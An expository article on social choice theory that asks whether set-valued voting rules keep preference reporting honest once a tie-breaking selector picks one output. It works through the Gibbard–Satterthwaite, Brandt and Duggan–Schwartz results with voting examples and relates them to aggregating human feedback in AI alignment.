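# Tie-breaking and sampling from permitted sets: does honest reporting survive the choice of a single output?

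## From a set of permitted answers to one output

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' conflicting preferences into a common decision. Economists and mathematicians developed it mainly for elections and committees, and computer scientists now apply it to AI systems whose users disagree about how the systems should behave. Many of the rules it studies return a set of acceptable answers rather than a single decision. Something else must then choose one, such as a fixed order of priority, a lottery, a chairperson or, in an AI system, the language model that writes the reply.

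How one output is chosen from the set can affect whether people report their preferences honestly. Some rules that return a set of permitted answers give nobody a clear reason to lie. But a person who can foresee or influence the choice from that set may still do better with a false report, and researchers disagree about how well the rule then protects against lying.

### Rules, permitted sets and selectors

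Each of n people ranks a finite list of possible answers from best to worst, and the list of all n rankings is the profile, P. A set-valued rule, F, turns every profile into a non-empty set of answers, F(P), called the permitted set. *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions* (Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer, 2021) uses this definition and notes the older name for such a rule, social choice correspondence. The selector, t, takes the profile and the permitted set and picks one member of that set. The composite rule, t(P, F(P)), applies F and then t.

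Suppose three people rank three drafts, a, b and c, of a chatbot's answer to a contested question. Person 1 ranks a above b and b above c. Person 2 puts a first and person 3 puts c first. The first-choices rule permits every answer that at least one participant ranks first, so F(P) = {a, c}. An alphabetical selector then returns a, a reverse-alphabetical one returns c, and a coin toss returns each with probability one half. Each selector gives a different composite rule, although F is the same in all three.

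The notation t(P, F(P)) follows *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022), which defines a tie-breaking mechanism as a function that takes a profile and a non-empty set of decisions and returns one decision from the set. The paper mentions two common kinds. Agenda tie-breaking uses a ranking of the answers fixed in advance, and fixed-voter tie-breaking uses the ranking submitted by one designated participant. An agenda does not depend on the profile, but a fixed voter's ranking is part of it, so the example above ends in c if person 3 is the fixed voter. Xia's mechanisms are deterministic. Here t may also be a lottery over the permitted set, in which case the composite rule returns a lottery too.

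One can write any single-answer rule in this form. As Xia observes, F can permit every answer at every profile, so that t alone chooses the output. Bubboloni and Gori (2017), in *Breaking ties in collective decision making*, start from a set-valued rule and read every single-valued refinement of it as a way of breaking its ties. The notation is therefore informative about how a given system works only when F excludes some answers and one can say which.

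### Why rules return sets

The simplest reason is symmetry. Two fairness conditions are standard in the field. Anonymity requires that the outcome depend only on the rankings submitted, not on who submitted them. Neutrality requires that the outcome not depend on the answers' names, so if everyone swaps two names throughout their rankings, the same two names are swapped in the outcome.

Suppose there are two people and two answers, x and y, and person 1 ranks x first while person 2 ranks y first. Xia uses this case to prove that no single-answer rule can satisfy both neutrality and anonymity. If the rule returns x, then by neutrality it must return y once x and y are swapped in both rankings. But the swap only changes which person holds which ranking, so by anonymity the rule must still return x, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies if the rule returns y. A set-valued rule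 avoids the contradiction by returning {x, y}.

Larger groups run into the same obstacle, though not at every size. Xia cites a result of the economist Hervé Moulin: with m answers and n people, a single-answer rule that is both anonymous and neutral is impossible exactly when m is a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. Such a rule exists for three answers and two people, since 2 is the only usable divisor and no sum of 2s makes 3. None exists for three answers and three people, as in the chatbot example, because of the Condorcet cycle, the profile with rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a gives the same three rankings, so nothing in the profile singles out any of the answers. Even when a rule that avoids ties exists, many rules in use can still produce them. Bubboloni and Gori point out that many classical rules always give a single result only with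 two answers and an odd number of people.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, Feys (2026) studies tie-breaking in general, for chess tournaments and sports leagues as well as votes. Feys shows that no strict tie-break can treat two tied items alike if some relabelling exchanges them and leaves all the available information unchanged. Every strict tie-break that respects these symmetries combines the part that the information forces with an arbitrary completion, such as a coin flip, alphabetical order or a seeding fixed before the contest.

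A permitted set can contain several answers even when the profile is not symmetric between them. In the chatbot example, two people put a first and one puts c first, so a simple count of first places would select a, but the first-choices rule still keeps c in the set. The rule is attractive because it resists misreporting. Brandt and colleagues, who call it the omninomination rule, list it among the rules that are strategy-proof in a weak sense that depends on how people compare sets. They also prove that, when people may be indifferent between some answers, wide classes of rules can have this resistance only if they return very large sets at some profiles. A designer who wants honest reports from F therefore tends to leave more of the choice to t, and the profile may contain a good deal of information that t can use.

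### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The best-known result on honest reporting concerns rules without this second step, which return one answer at each profile. Such a rule f is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the others report. That is, for every profile P, participant i and false ranking Q, the answer f(P) is at least as high in i's true ranking as the answer f returns when i submits Q and everyone else's ranking stays the same.

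Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the following theorem.

> Suppose f assigns exactly one answer to every profile of strict rankings over a finite set of answers, and at least three answers occur as outcomes of f. If f is strategy-proof, then f is dictatorial, meaning that at every profile it returns the answer that the same participant ranks highest among those that occur as outcomes.

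All the conditions are needed. With only two possible answers and an odd number of people, majority vote is strategy-proof and gives everyone the same influence. The condition about "every possible profile" is needed because strategy-proof, non-dictatorial rules exist when people's preferences follow a restricted pattern.

The theorem covers only rules that return exactly one answer, so it does not apply to the first-choices rule, which returned {a, c} above. Brandt and colleagues call this single-answer requirement perhaps the theorem's most controversial assumption, because it clashes with anonymity and neutrality in the two-person case. But a person's ranking of single answers does not determine whether they would prefer {a, c} or {b}, so "gain" needs a further definition before anyone can call a set-valued rule strategy-proof. If a selector then always picks one definite answer from the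 set, the rule and selector together form a single-answer rule, which the theorem covers.

### Where the two stages arise in AI

Developers adjust language models to human wishes largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments as a numerical score, and further training shifts the policy model, which produces the final output, towards high-scoring responses. The evaluators often disagree, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this makes RLHF a problem of social choice. Much of the later work on AI preference aggregation starts from their position paper.

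One of their proposals comes close to the two stages described above. A model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response. When a prompt arrives, the system generates many candidate responses and many simulated evaluators who represent the affected population, then applies a social choice rule to the predicted ratings. The rule may return a single winner, several responses that the system merges into a list, or a probability distribution. Conitzer and colleagues add that language models already respond at random to some extent, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may even be unfair. Merging differs from selecting because a list of three permitted responses is a new text that no evaluator rated, whereas a selector in the sense used here returns a member of the permitted set.

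The same paper describes what strategic feedback could look like. An evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two colleagues to give it 6. Honest ratings would average 5, but by reporting 0 the evaluator lowers the average to 4, which is closer to 3. If the system takes the median instead, the lie has no effect, because the median is 6 either way. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the evaluator wants only to bring the result close to a personal ideal, which excludes many of the rankings that the theorem allows people to hold.

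*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) models a deployed system more directly, as f(X, P1, …, Pn) = Y, where X is the user's prompt, each Pi is one stakeholder's input and Y is the output. One example is a chatbot that advises secondary school students on university programmes. Educational authorities ask that it cover public and private institutions, parents' associations ask for scholarships and admission requirements, and eight institutions each want prominence for their own agenda. Many replies would satisfy both the authorities and the parents. The choice among them determines which universities a student hears about, so the institutions have good reason to care how it is made.

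This two-stage reading is an interpretation, since Bachmann and colleagues' function returns one outcome and contains no permitted set. They refer to a range of possible outcomes for a given prompt, but that range is everything the system could produce under any stakeholder input. They also say that current AI systems often are not designed as social choice functions, and either ignore stakeholder input or have no way to receive it.

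Standard RLHF does not produce a permitted set either. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey the steps from judgments to scores to behaviour. In the idealized case, training gives each response y a probability proportional to π(y) · exp(β · r(y)), where π(y) is its probability before this training, r(y) is its reward and β sets how strongly reward counts. Between two responses that were equally likely before this training and whose rewards differ by 1, the better one has a probability of about 73 per cent when β = 1 and about 99.3 per cent when β = 5. The weaker response becomes rare, but no value of β excludes it. If there is a permitted set, it is everything the model could have written before this training, as under Xia's rule that permits every answer.

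In constitutional AI, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model revises draft responses using principles drawn from a list, and the revised responses serve as training data. One can say that the principles determine which responses are acceptable and that the policy model writes one of them. But no component computes the set of acceptable responses, and nothing guarantees that the output belongs to it. F and t therefore only describe such a system, and the accuracy of that description depends on how reliably the model stays within bounds that nobody has listed.

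Some proposals do produce permitted sets in the strict sense. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) study agents with different goals who need a common policy, a plan of action for every situation. One of their solutions is the proportional veto core, the set of policies that no coalition can block. A coalition's veto power equals its share of the agents, so 60 per cent of the agents can block a policy if they all prefer to it every policy in some collection containing slightly more than 40 per cent of all policies. An algorithm computes one policy in the core.

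*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) provides the clearest case. Stakeholders must all approve an AI deployment, and the candidates are lotteries over a few options, such as sending 90 per cent of traffic to a capable but riskier model and the rest to a safer one. Each stakeholder accepts a lottery if its expected value reaches a personal minimum. The algorithm asks stakeholders to accept or reject lotteries until it can output one that everybody accepts or certify that none exists. The possibility that none exists is a departure from the definition of F, under which a permitted set is never empty. The table shows the paper's example with three stakeholders and three options. The last column, added here, shows a second lottery calculated from the same numbers.

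| Stakeholder | Value of options 1, 2, 3 | Minimum | Lottery (0.25, 0.60, 0.15) | Lottery (0.20, 0.65, 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.2, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both lotteries clear every minimum, so both are permitted. Stakeholder 1 prefers the one on the left and stakeholder 2 the one on the right. Unanimous acceptance doesn't settle this conflict, so the selector is whatever makes the algorithm stop at one lottery rather than the other. Choo and colleagues assume that stakeholders accept and reject lotteries truthfully. But a stakeholder who understood the search might see an advantage in rejecting a lottery that was good enough.

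### A misreport in the running example

To see such a temptation with the three drafts, suppose person 1 values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. These numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly a person prefers one answer to another and let us compare lotteries by their expected value. Person 1 likes b almost as much as a and wants above all to avoid c.

With honest reports, the first-choices rule permits {a, c}. Suppose person 1 falsely puts b first. Person 2 still puts a first and person 3 still puts c first, so each draft now has one first place and the rule permits {a, b, c}. The lie adds b, which person 1 likes nearly as much as their favorite, and removes nothing from the set.

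Whether this lie helps person 1 depends on the selector. If the selector picks c from {a, c} and b from {a, b, c}, the lie raises person 1's utility from 0 to 0.9. If it picks a from the smaller set and b from the larger, the lie lowers person 1's utility from 1 to 0.9. If it picks a from the smaller set and c from the larger, the lie lowers it from 1 to 0. The lie makes no difference if the selector returns the same draft from both sets. The first-choices rule determines only the two sets, so person 1 cannot work out the value of the lie without some knowledge of the selector, or at least some belief about it.

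## The view that ignorance of the selector protects honesty

Several theorists have treated ignorance of the selector as a safeguard for honesty. If people know nothing about how the selector chooses, they cannot tell whether a lie would help, and one can judge a rule by its permitted sets alone. A lie then counts as a successful manipulation only if the set it produces is better for the liar than the honest set, however the selector chooses from each. Brandt (2015), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, asks whether a designer can use people's uncertainty about the tie-break to make a rule strategy-proof.

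The idea goes back to the years just after the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, when several authors objected to its condition that a rule return exactly one answer. Brandt quotes Gärdenfors, who called the condition "a rather restrictive and unnatural assumption" in *Manipulation of social choice functions* (1976), and Kelly, who called it "unreasonable" in *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness* (1977). Brandt also counts Salvador Barberà, who published two papers on the subject in 1977, among the critics.

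These authors did not deny that a group usually needs one answer in the end, which Brandt calls a well-motivated practical requirement. He objects to deriving that answer from the rankings alone, which clashes with anonymity and neutrality. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (Brandt and Lederer, 2021) describes the alternative, in which the rule identifies the acceptable answers and a lottery, a chairperson or a committee then picks one without regard to the rankings. Its examples come from American politics, where some states settle tied elections by lot and the Vice President breaks ties in the Senate.

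The argument works only if the final choice from the permitted set does not depend on the ballots. On this view, a lie that leaves the permitted set unchanged never counts as a manipulation. But if the selector used the ballots, such a lie could still change the final answer.

The view makes the strong assumption that a liar is ignorant only of the selector. A rule passes only if no lie succeeds at any profile, so it must withstand lies from people who know exactly how everyone else will vote. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, consider that much knowledge unrealistic in many settings.

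### Comparing sets without knowing the selector

Applying this view requires a set extension, a principle that derives a person's preferences over sets from their ranking of single answers. Kelly's extension is the most cautious of those in common use. It ranks a set X above a different set Y if every answer in X is at least as good as every answer in Y. If the person's ranking is strict, X and Y can then share at most one answer, which must be the worst in X and the best in Y.

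Gärdenfors named the other extension after Peter Fishburn because it is the weakest one that satisfies certain of Fishburn's axioms. Under this extension, X is better than Y if every answer found only in X is better than every answer in Y, and every answer found only in Y is worse than every answer in X.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*, Brandt and Brill (2011) explain what a person would have to know about the selector for each extension to make sense. The table applies both extensions to a person who ranks a above b and b above c.

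| | Kelly's extension | Fishburn's extension |
|---|---|---|
| What the person knows about the selector | Nothing: it may pick any answer from each set, with any probabilities | It follows one fixed order of the answers, but the person does not know which |
| {a} against {b, c} | {a} is better | {a} is better |
| {a, b} against {a, b, c} | No verdict | {a, b} is better |
| {a, c} against {b} | No verdict | No verdict |

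The second comparison shows the effect of a fixed order. A wholly unknown selector might pick b from {a, b} and a from {a, b, c}, so the person cannot be sure that the smaller set is better. If a selector with a fixed order picks a from {a, b, c}, it ranks a above b and so also picks a from {a, b}. Removing c can therefore change the outcome only by replacing c with something better. Brandt and Lederer mention a second reading of Fishburn's extension, in which the selector is a lottery. Each answer has a fixed but unknown weight, and its chance of being picked from a set is proportional to that weight.

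Neither extension compares {a, c} with {b}, because that depends on how the person feels about risk. Other principles do compare them. For example, Endriss (2023) explains in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* that an optimist looks only at the best answer in each set and a pessimist only at the worst.

In the running example, person 1, whose true ranking is a-b-c, enlarges the permitted set from {a, c} to {a, b, c} by falsely putting b first. Under Kelly's extension the larger set is not an improvement, because it contains b and c, which are worse than a. Fishburn's extension gives the same result, because the lie adds only b, which would have to be better than both a and c but is worse than a.

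Checking the six possible orders of the three drafts confirms this. Under four of them, the selector picks the same draft from both sets. Under the other two, it picks b from the larger set. The lie helps if the order is b-c-a, because the selector would have picked c from the honest set, and hurts if the order is b-a-c, because it would have picked a. Person 1 knows only that the selector follows some order, so they cannot rule out a loss.

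This result shows only that the lie is not a safe gain, not that honesty is the better choice. Person 1 would lose 0.1 in utility under one order and gain 0.9 under the other, and neither extension takes account of the difference in size. To conclude that people will report honestly, one has to assume that people who see no safe gain from lying don't lie. That is plausible for someone who has no idea what the selector will do. Brandt and Brill suggest that Kelly's extension might suit a protocol for "unpredictable" random selection, one so opaque that people could not form sensible probabilities about it, but they leave its design to future work.

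### Brandt's theorem

The first results about Kelly's extension were discouraging. Kelly and Barberà (1977), in *Manipulation of social decision functions*, independently proved that a large class of rules remains manipulable even by this cautious standard, namely the non-trivial rules that behave as if the group had a reasonably consistent preference of its own and always chose the best answers according to it. Kelly thought one could plausibly read the result as a criticism of the consistency requirement, which is very restrictive even without any concern for honesty. Both left open whether attractive rules outside the class could resist manipulation.

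Brandt and colleagues report that Barberà's other paper of that year, *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms That Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, found that, under mild assumptions, positively responsive rules also fail. Under such a rule, a tied answer wins outright as soon as one person moves it up. Ties are therefore rare, and ignorance of the selector cannot protect honesty when the selector is hardly ever used.

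Brandt answered the open question with a condition called set-monotonicity. It requires the permitted set to stay the same whenever one participant moves an excluded answer down one place in their ranking.

> **Theorem (Brandt).** When all rankings are strict, every set-monotonic rule is Kelly-strategy-proof.

The proof first extends the condition from single swaps to larger changes of ranking. Suppose a participant changes their ranking but keeps every permitted answer above everything it was above before. Swapping neighbors, one pair at a time, can then turn the old ranking into the new one. No swap moves a permitted answer down, because that answer would then fall below something it used to rank above. Each swap therefore lowers an excluded answer, so by set-monotonicity the permitted set never changes.

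Suppose, for contradiction, that a lie succeeds. Let Y be the permitted set under honest reporting and X the permitted set after the lie. The two sets differ, and the liar's true ranking places every answer in X at least as high as every answer in Y. The next step is to construct a third ballot.

1. Let m be the answer in X that the liar truly likes least. Divide all the answers into an upper group, which consists of m and everything truly better than m, and a lower group, which consists of everything truly worse than m. All of X lies in the upper group. All of Y lies in the lower group, except that Y may also contain m.
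2. Form a hybrid ranking that places the whole upper group above the whole lower group. Order the upper group as in the false ranking and the lower group as in the true one.
3. Compare the hybrid with the true ranking. The lower group has kept its order, and m still stands above all of it. Every answer in Y therefore stands above everything it stood above before, so the hybrid ballot yields Y.
4. Compare the hybrid with the false ranking. The upper group has kept the order it had in the lie and now stands above the whole lower group. Every answer in X therefore stands above everything it stood above before, so the hybrid ballot yields X.

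A rule returns only one permitted set at a given profile, so X and Y must be the same set. This contradicts the assumption that the lie changed the set.

For example, suppose the true ranking a-b-c-d yields {c, d} and the false ranking b-d-a-c yields {a, b}. Here m is b, and the hybrid ranking is b-a-c-d. Moving a below b turns the true ranking into the hybrid, and the set remains {c, d} because a is outside it. Moving d below a and then below c turns the false ranking into the hybrid, and the set remains {a, b} because d is outside it. The hybrid ranking would have to produce both sets, so no set-monotonic rule can reward this lie.

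Brandt notes that the proof extends to groups, so no coalition can misreport in a way that gives all its members a better set. He also reconciles the theorem with the impossibility results for single-answer rules. For those rules, set-monotonicity is equivalent to an older condition, Maskin-monotonicity. When people may hold any strict ranking, the only single-answer rules that satisfy this condition are dictatorial or have fewer than three possible outcomes. A rule that returns larger sets has more freedom, because set-monotonicity doesn't restrict what happens when someone moves a permitted answer down their ranking.

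### Which rules pass

The first-choices rule is the easiest to check. If y is excluded, nobody ranks it first. Moving it down therefore changes nobody's first choice, so the permitted set stays the same.

The Pareto rule permits every answer except those that are Pareto-dominated. An answer y is dominated if there is another answer z that everyone ranks above it. If someone moves a dominated y further down their ranking, y stays excluded. Any answer that y dominated before the move also stays excluded, because everyone ranks z above that answer too. Allan Feldman studied this rule in *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule* (1979) and found it nonmanipulable in some important ways.

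The other rules that pass rely on majority comparisons between pairs of answers. When there is a Condorcet winner, all of them return only that answer.

- The Condorcet rule permits every answer if there is no Condorcet winner.
- The top cycle is the smallest set in which every member beats every answer outside the set by a majority.
- The minimal covering set is the smallest set that has a good reason to exclude each outsider. For every outsider y, some member x beats y. Within the set, x also beats everything that y beats, and anything that beats x also beats y.
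- The bipartisan set comes from a game in which two players each name an answer and the one whose answer has a majority over the other's wins a point. It contains every answer that a player names with positive probability in some equilibrium of the game.

The next table combines results from Brandt, Brandt and Brill, and Brandt and colleagues. Its last column covers people who may be indifferent between some answers.

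| Rule | Kelly, strict rankings | Fishburn, strict rankings | Kelly, indifference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choices rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Pareto rule | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Condorcet rule | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Top cycle | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Minimal covering set | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Bipartisan set | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Plurality | Fails | Fails | Fails |
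| Borda's rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Copeland's rule | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Plurality permits the answers ranked first on the most ballots. Borda's rule gives an answer one point for every answer ranked below it on each ballot and permits the answers with the highest total. Copeland's rule compares answers by their records in pairwise majority votes. Most of the familiar voting rules are in this lower part of the table, and the rules that pass tend to return larger sets.

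Set-monotonicity is sufficient for passing but not necessary. The uncovered set, a larger relative of the minimal covering set, violates it but is still Kelly-strategy-proof when rankings are strict. (Brandt and Brill list the uncovered set among the rules that fail, but they also allow individual preferences that run in a circle.) Passing is also not enough to make a rule good, because, as Brandt points out, a rule can pass trivially. If a rule always permits more than half of the answers plus one, any two of its sets share several answers, and Kelly's extension never ranks one such set above another.

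Under plurality, a lie can work even when the liar knows nothing about the selector. Suppose there are five people. One ranks a above b and b above c, two put b first, and two put c first. If everyone is honest, b and c tie with two first places each, and the rule permits {b, c}. If the first person votes for b instead, b has three first places, and the rule permits only {b}.

The liar prefers b to c. If the selector would have picked b from the honest set, the lie makes no difference, and if it would have picked c, the lie replaces c with b. The lie therefore can't hurt the liar, whether the selector uses a fixed order, a lottery or an unpredictable method. The same swap shows why Brandt's theorem doesn't cover plurality, since moving draft a below b changed the permitted set even though a was outside it.

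The verdict depends on whether Kelly's extension requires "at least as good" or "strictly better". *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) uses the strict form, under which {b} is not better than {b, c}, because b is in both sets and is not better than itself. Brandt attributes that comparison to later work by Klaus Nehring and uses the weaker wording. The weaker wording suits this question better, since a person who cannot lose and might gain has a clear reason to lie.

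The same ballots can also give someone a reason to lie under Borda's rule. In a profile from Brandt and Lederer, with the answers renamed to match this example, the two supporters of c rank c-a-b and the two supporters of b rank b-c-a. If the fifth person honestly reports a-b-c, then c has 6 points, b has 5 and a has 4, so the rule permits only c, the worst outcome for that person. If the person reports b-a-c, both b and c have 6 points and the rule permits {b, c}. This lie, too, cannot leave the person worse off, whichever answer the selector picks.

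The plurality lie requires very little knowledge of the other ballots. Suppose the fifth person knows only that an honest report would produce a tie between b and c. Then b and c have equally many first places, and one more for b would break the tie. Berzi and colleagues study this situation, in which each person can foresee the permitted set an honest report would produce but knows nothing else about the others' rankings. They find that Borda's rule, plurality and negative plurality, which counts last places instead of first, differ considerably in how manipulable they are, and that the results depend strongly on the numbers of people and answers.

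### What a little knowledge of the selector changes

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set protect honest reporting under Kelly's extension but not under Fishburn's. Brandt and Brill show the failure with five people, whose rankings are d-e-a-b-c, c-b-a-e-d, b-c-e-a-d, e-a-b-d-c and d-c-a-b-e. Both rules permit {a, b, c}. If the first person swaps b and c, c beats b by three votes to two instead of losing to it, and both rules then permit all five answers.

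The lie adds d and e, the liar's two favorites, to the permitted set and removes nothing. Under any fixed order, the final answer either stays the same or becomes d or e, so the liar cannot end up worse off. If nothing is known about the selector, it might pick a from the small set and c from the large one, which is why Kelly's extension does not count the change as an improvement. The liar needs to learn only that the selector follows some fixed order.

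Few rules survive this modest increase in knowledge. Brandt and Lederer list the first-choices rule, the Pareto rule, the Condorcet rule and the top cycle, along with some variants that combine the Pareto rule with one of the majority rules. They also prove that the top cycle is the only rule with all of the following properties:

- it depends only on the margins of the pairwise majority votes;
- no lie yields a better set under Fishburn's extension;
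- every non-empty set of answers is the permitted set at some profile;
- copying the whole electorate does not change the result.

The top cycle can contain an answer that everyone ranks below some other answer. Brandt and Lederer consider this tolerable because it should rarely happen in large electorates. Deleting the Pareto-dominated answers before taking the top cycle avoids the problem and still passes under Fishburn's extension, but deleting them afterwards does not work.

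A rule can pass under Fishburn's extension and still reward a lie under some fixed order. The first-choices rule passes, yet in the running example person 1 gains by lying if the order is b-c-a. Person 1's ignorance of the order is what protects honesty under this rule. For honesty to be best under every fixed order, the honest set would have to be at least as good, under Fishburn's extension, as every set that a lie could produce. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) equates this stronger condition with strategy-proofness under every fixed tie-break order. According to a theorem by Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou that Brandt and Lederer cite, only dictatorial rules and rules that always return the same result satisfy it.

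### Indifference between answers

The results for strict rankings assume that nobody is indifferent between two answers. Brandt and colleagues see little justification for this assumption. A voter who cares strongly about the environment may find all parties that deny climate change equally unacceptable, and few people can put twenty options in a strict order.

If people may be indifferent between answers, every rule that returns only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is manipulable under Kelly's extension, provided there are at least three answers and enough people. This is the second theorem in Brandt's paper, and with three answers the proof uses nine people. Two rank a last and are indifferent between b and c, two rank b last and are indifferent between a and c, and two rank c last and are indifferent between a and b. The other three rank the answers c-a-b, a-b-c and b-c-a.

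The rule must permit at least one answer, and the three answers are symmetric in the profile, so we can assume that the rule permits b. If the two people who put b last both pretend to prefer a to c, then a beats c by five votes to four. It also beats b by four to three, since two people are indifferent between a and b. This makes a the Condorcet winner, so the rule must return {a}.

Suppose the two people change their ballots one after the other. If b is no longer permitted after the first change, the first person has gained, because they rank b last and the other two answers equally. If b is still permitted, we can treat the profile after the first change as the honest one. The second person then gains by replacing a set that contains b with {a}. So one of the two lies must succeed, whichever set the rule returns after the first change.

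Ignorance of the selector gives no protection here because the liars risk nothing. They do not care whether the final answer is a or c, so they can pretend to prefer one in order to exclude b. With strict rankings, promoting a over c would misrepresent a real preference. The Pareto rule and the first-choices rule remain secure under Kelly's extension because they do not always return a Condorcet winner alone. Brandt and colleagues report that, even with indifference, nobody can get a better set from the majority rules in the table by abstaining.

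The Pareto rule's resistance to manipulation depends on how little people know about the selector. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* summarizes a 2022 result that, when people may be indifferent and a lottery or a fixed order makes the final choice, every rule that treats all participants alike and never permits a Pareto-dominated answer is manipulable. Brandt and Lederer describe the same result in terms of Fishburn's extension. The Pareto rule meets both conditions, so with indifference it becomes manipulable once people know that the selector follows a fixed order, even if they know nothing about the order itself.

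## The view that any belief about the selector brings manipulation back

Kelly's and Fishburn's extensions leave many pairs of sets unranked, and a lie that moves the outcome between two such sets never counts as a manipulation. The main objection is that anyone who has some idea of what the selector will do can rank them. For example, neither extension compares {b} with {a, c}. Person 1 in the running example values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0, so {b} is worth 0.9 to them, and {a, c} is worth the probability that the selector picks a. Person 1 therefore prefers {b} unless they think a has at least a 90 per cent chance, and a rough guess about the selector is enough to settle that.

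Some early extensions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumed that everyone assigned the same probabilities to the possible outcomes of a tie. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, accept this assumption for ties broken by chance but point out that many ties are broken in other ways. For example, after the American presidential election of 1824 failed to produce a winner, the House of Representatives chose the president, and its choice surprised some voters more than others. Duggan and Schwartz wanted a theorem that would hold even if people had different beliefs about the selector.

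### The Duggan–Schwartz theorem

The theorem uses four conditions on a set-valued rule:

- Non-manipulability: no participant ever has a successful lie, in a sense explained below.
- Citizens' sovereignty: every answer belongs to the permitted set at some profile, perhaps alongside others.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no participant whose first choice is always the only permitted answer.
- Residual resoluteness: suppose all participants but one submit the same ranking, with x first and y second, and the remaining participant submits either that ranking or the same ranking with x and y swapped. The rule then permits only one answer.

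> **Theorem (Duggan and Schwartz).** With at least three answers and strict rankings, no set-valued rule satisfies all four conditions.

Non-dictatorship is a weak condition here, since any rule that ever permits two answers at once satisfies it. Residual resoluteness is more restrictive. In a group of a hundred, it requires a single winner when 99 people agree on the entire ranking and the last person differs from them at most about the order of the top two answers. In a group of two, it requires a single winner even when each person puts a different answer first. Duggan and Schwartz concede that this is quite restrictive for two people but can imagine no objection to it in larger groups.

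This view depends mainly on how a successful lie is defined. Suppose a lie changes the permitted set from X to Y. Take any lottery over X that gives every answer in X a positive probability, and any such lottery over Y. The lie succeeds if, for every such pair of lotteries, some utility function that fits the liar's true ranking gives the lottery over Y a higher expected value. A lie that leaves the set unchanged never succeeds, because the two lotteries might be identical.

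The order of the steps matters because the beliefs come first and the utility function may depend on them. If the lie instead had to be better for a single utility function under every pair of lotteries, the test would be as strict as Kelly's, because one of those pairs puts nearly all the probability on the best answer in X and the worst in Y. Duggan and Schwartz note that the four conditions would then be compatible. Their example is the Condorcet rule with three people and three answers, which they credit to an anonymous referee.

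### The three-person cycle

The example uses the Condorcet cycle, with rankings a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b. a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. There is no Condorcet winner, so the Condorcet rule permits all three answers.

Now suppose the first person falsely reports b-a-c. This reverses the vote between a and b, so b beats both a and c by two votes to one, and the rule permits only {b}. This is not an improvement for the liar under Kelly's extension or Fishburn's, because the set permitted under honest reporting contains a, which the liar prefers to b.

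Suppose the liar believes the selector would pick a, b and c from the full set with probabilities p, q and r. Let the utilities of a, b and c be 1, v and 0. Honesty gives an expected utility of p + qv and the lie gives v, so the lie is better whenever v is greater than p / (p + r). This fraction is always below 1 because the selector has some chance of picking c. So for any such belief, there is a value of v below 1 at which the lie is better.

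| Believed chances of a, b, c | The lie pays if b is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99 |

Someone with person 1's utilities from the running example, who values b at 0.9, gains under the beliefs in the top three rows and loses under those in the last. To decide whether to manipulate, they only need to judge whether a is more than nine times as likely as c. No value of v produces a gain under every possible belief, so the rule passes Kelly's test.

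With at least three people, any rule that returns only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one also satisfies citizens' sovereignty, non-dictatorship and residual resoluteness. Residual resoluteness holds because, in the near-unanimous profiles it describes, x beats y by a majority and everything else unanimously. By the theorem, all such rules are manipulable, including the top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, even though these three pass Kelly's test with strict rankings.

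### Optimists and pessimists

One can restate the test without probabilities. An optimist judges a set by its best answer and a pessimist by its worst. According to Duggan and Schwartz, a lie succeeds exactly when an optimist or a pessimist with the liar's ranking would welcome it. In the cycle, a pessimist gains because the worst answer in the set improves from c to b, while an optimist loses because the best answer falls from a to b.

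If the lie adds an answer better than everything in the honest set, a high enough utility for that answer makes the lie worthwhile, however unlikely the selector is to pick it. Similarly, if the lie removes an answer worse than everything in the new set, a low enough utility for that answer makes the lie worthwhile.

If neither is the case, the lie doesn't help under some beliefs. For example, a person might expect the selector to pick the best answer from the honest set and the worst from the set the lie produces, with a small chance for each of the others. Honesty then gives this person at least as good a chance of an answer at or above any given level of their ranking, so no utility function that fits the ranking can favor the lie.

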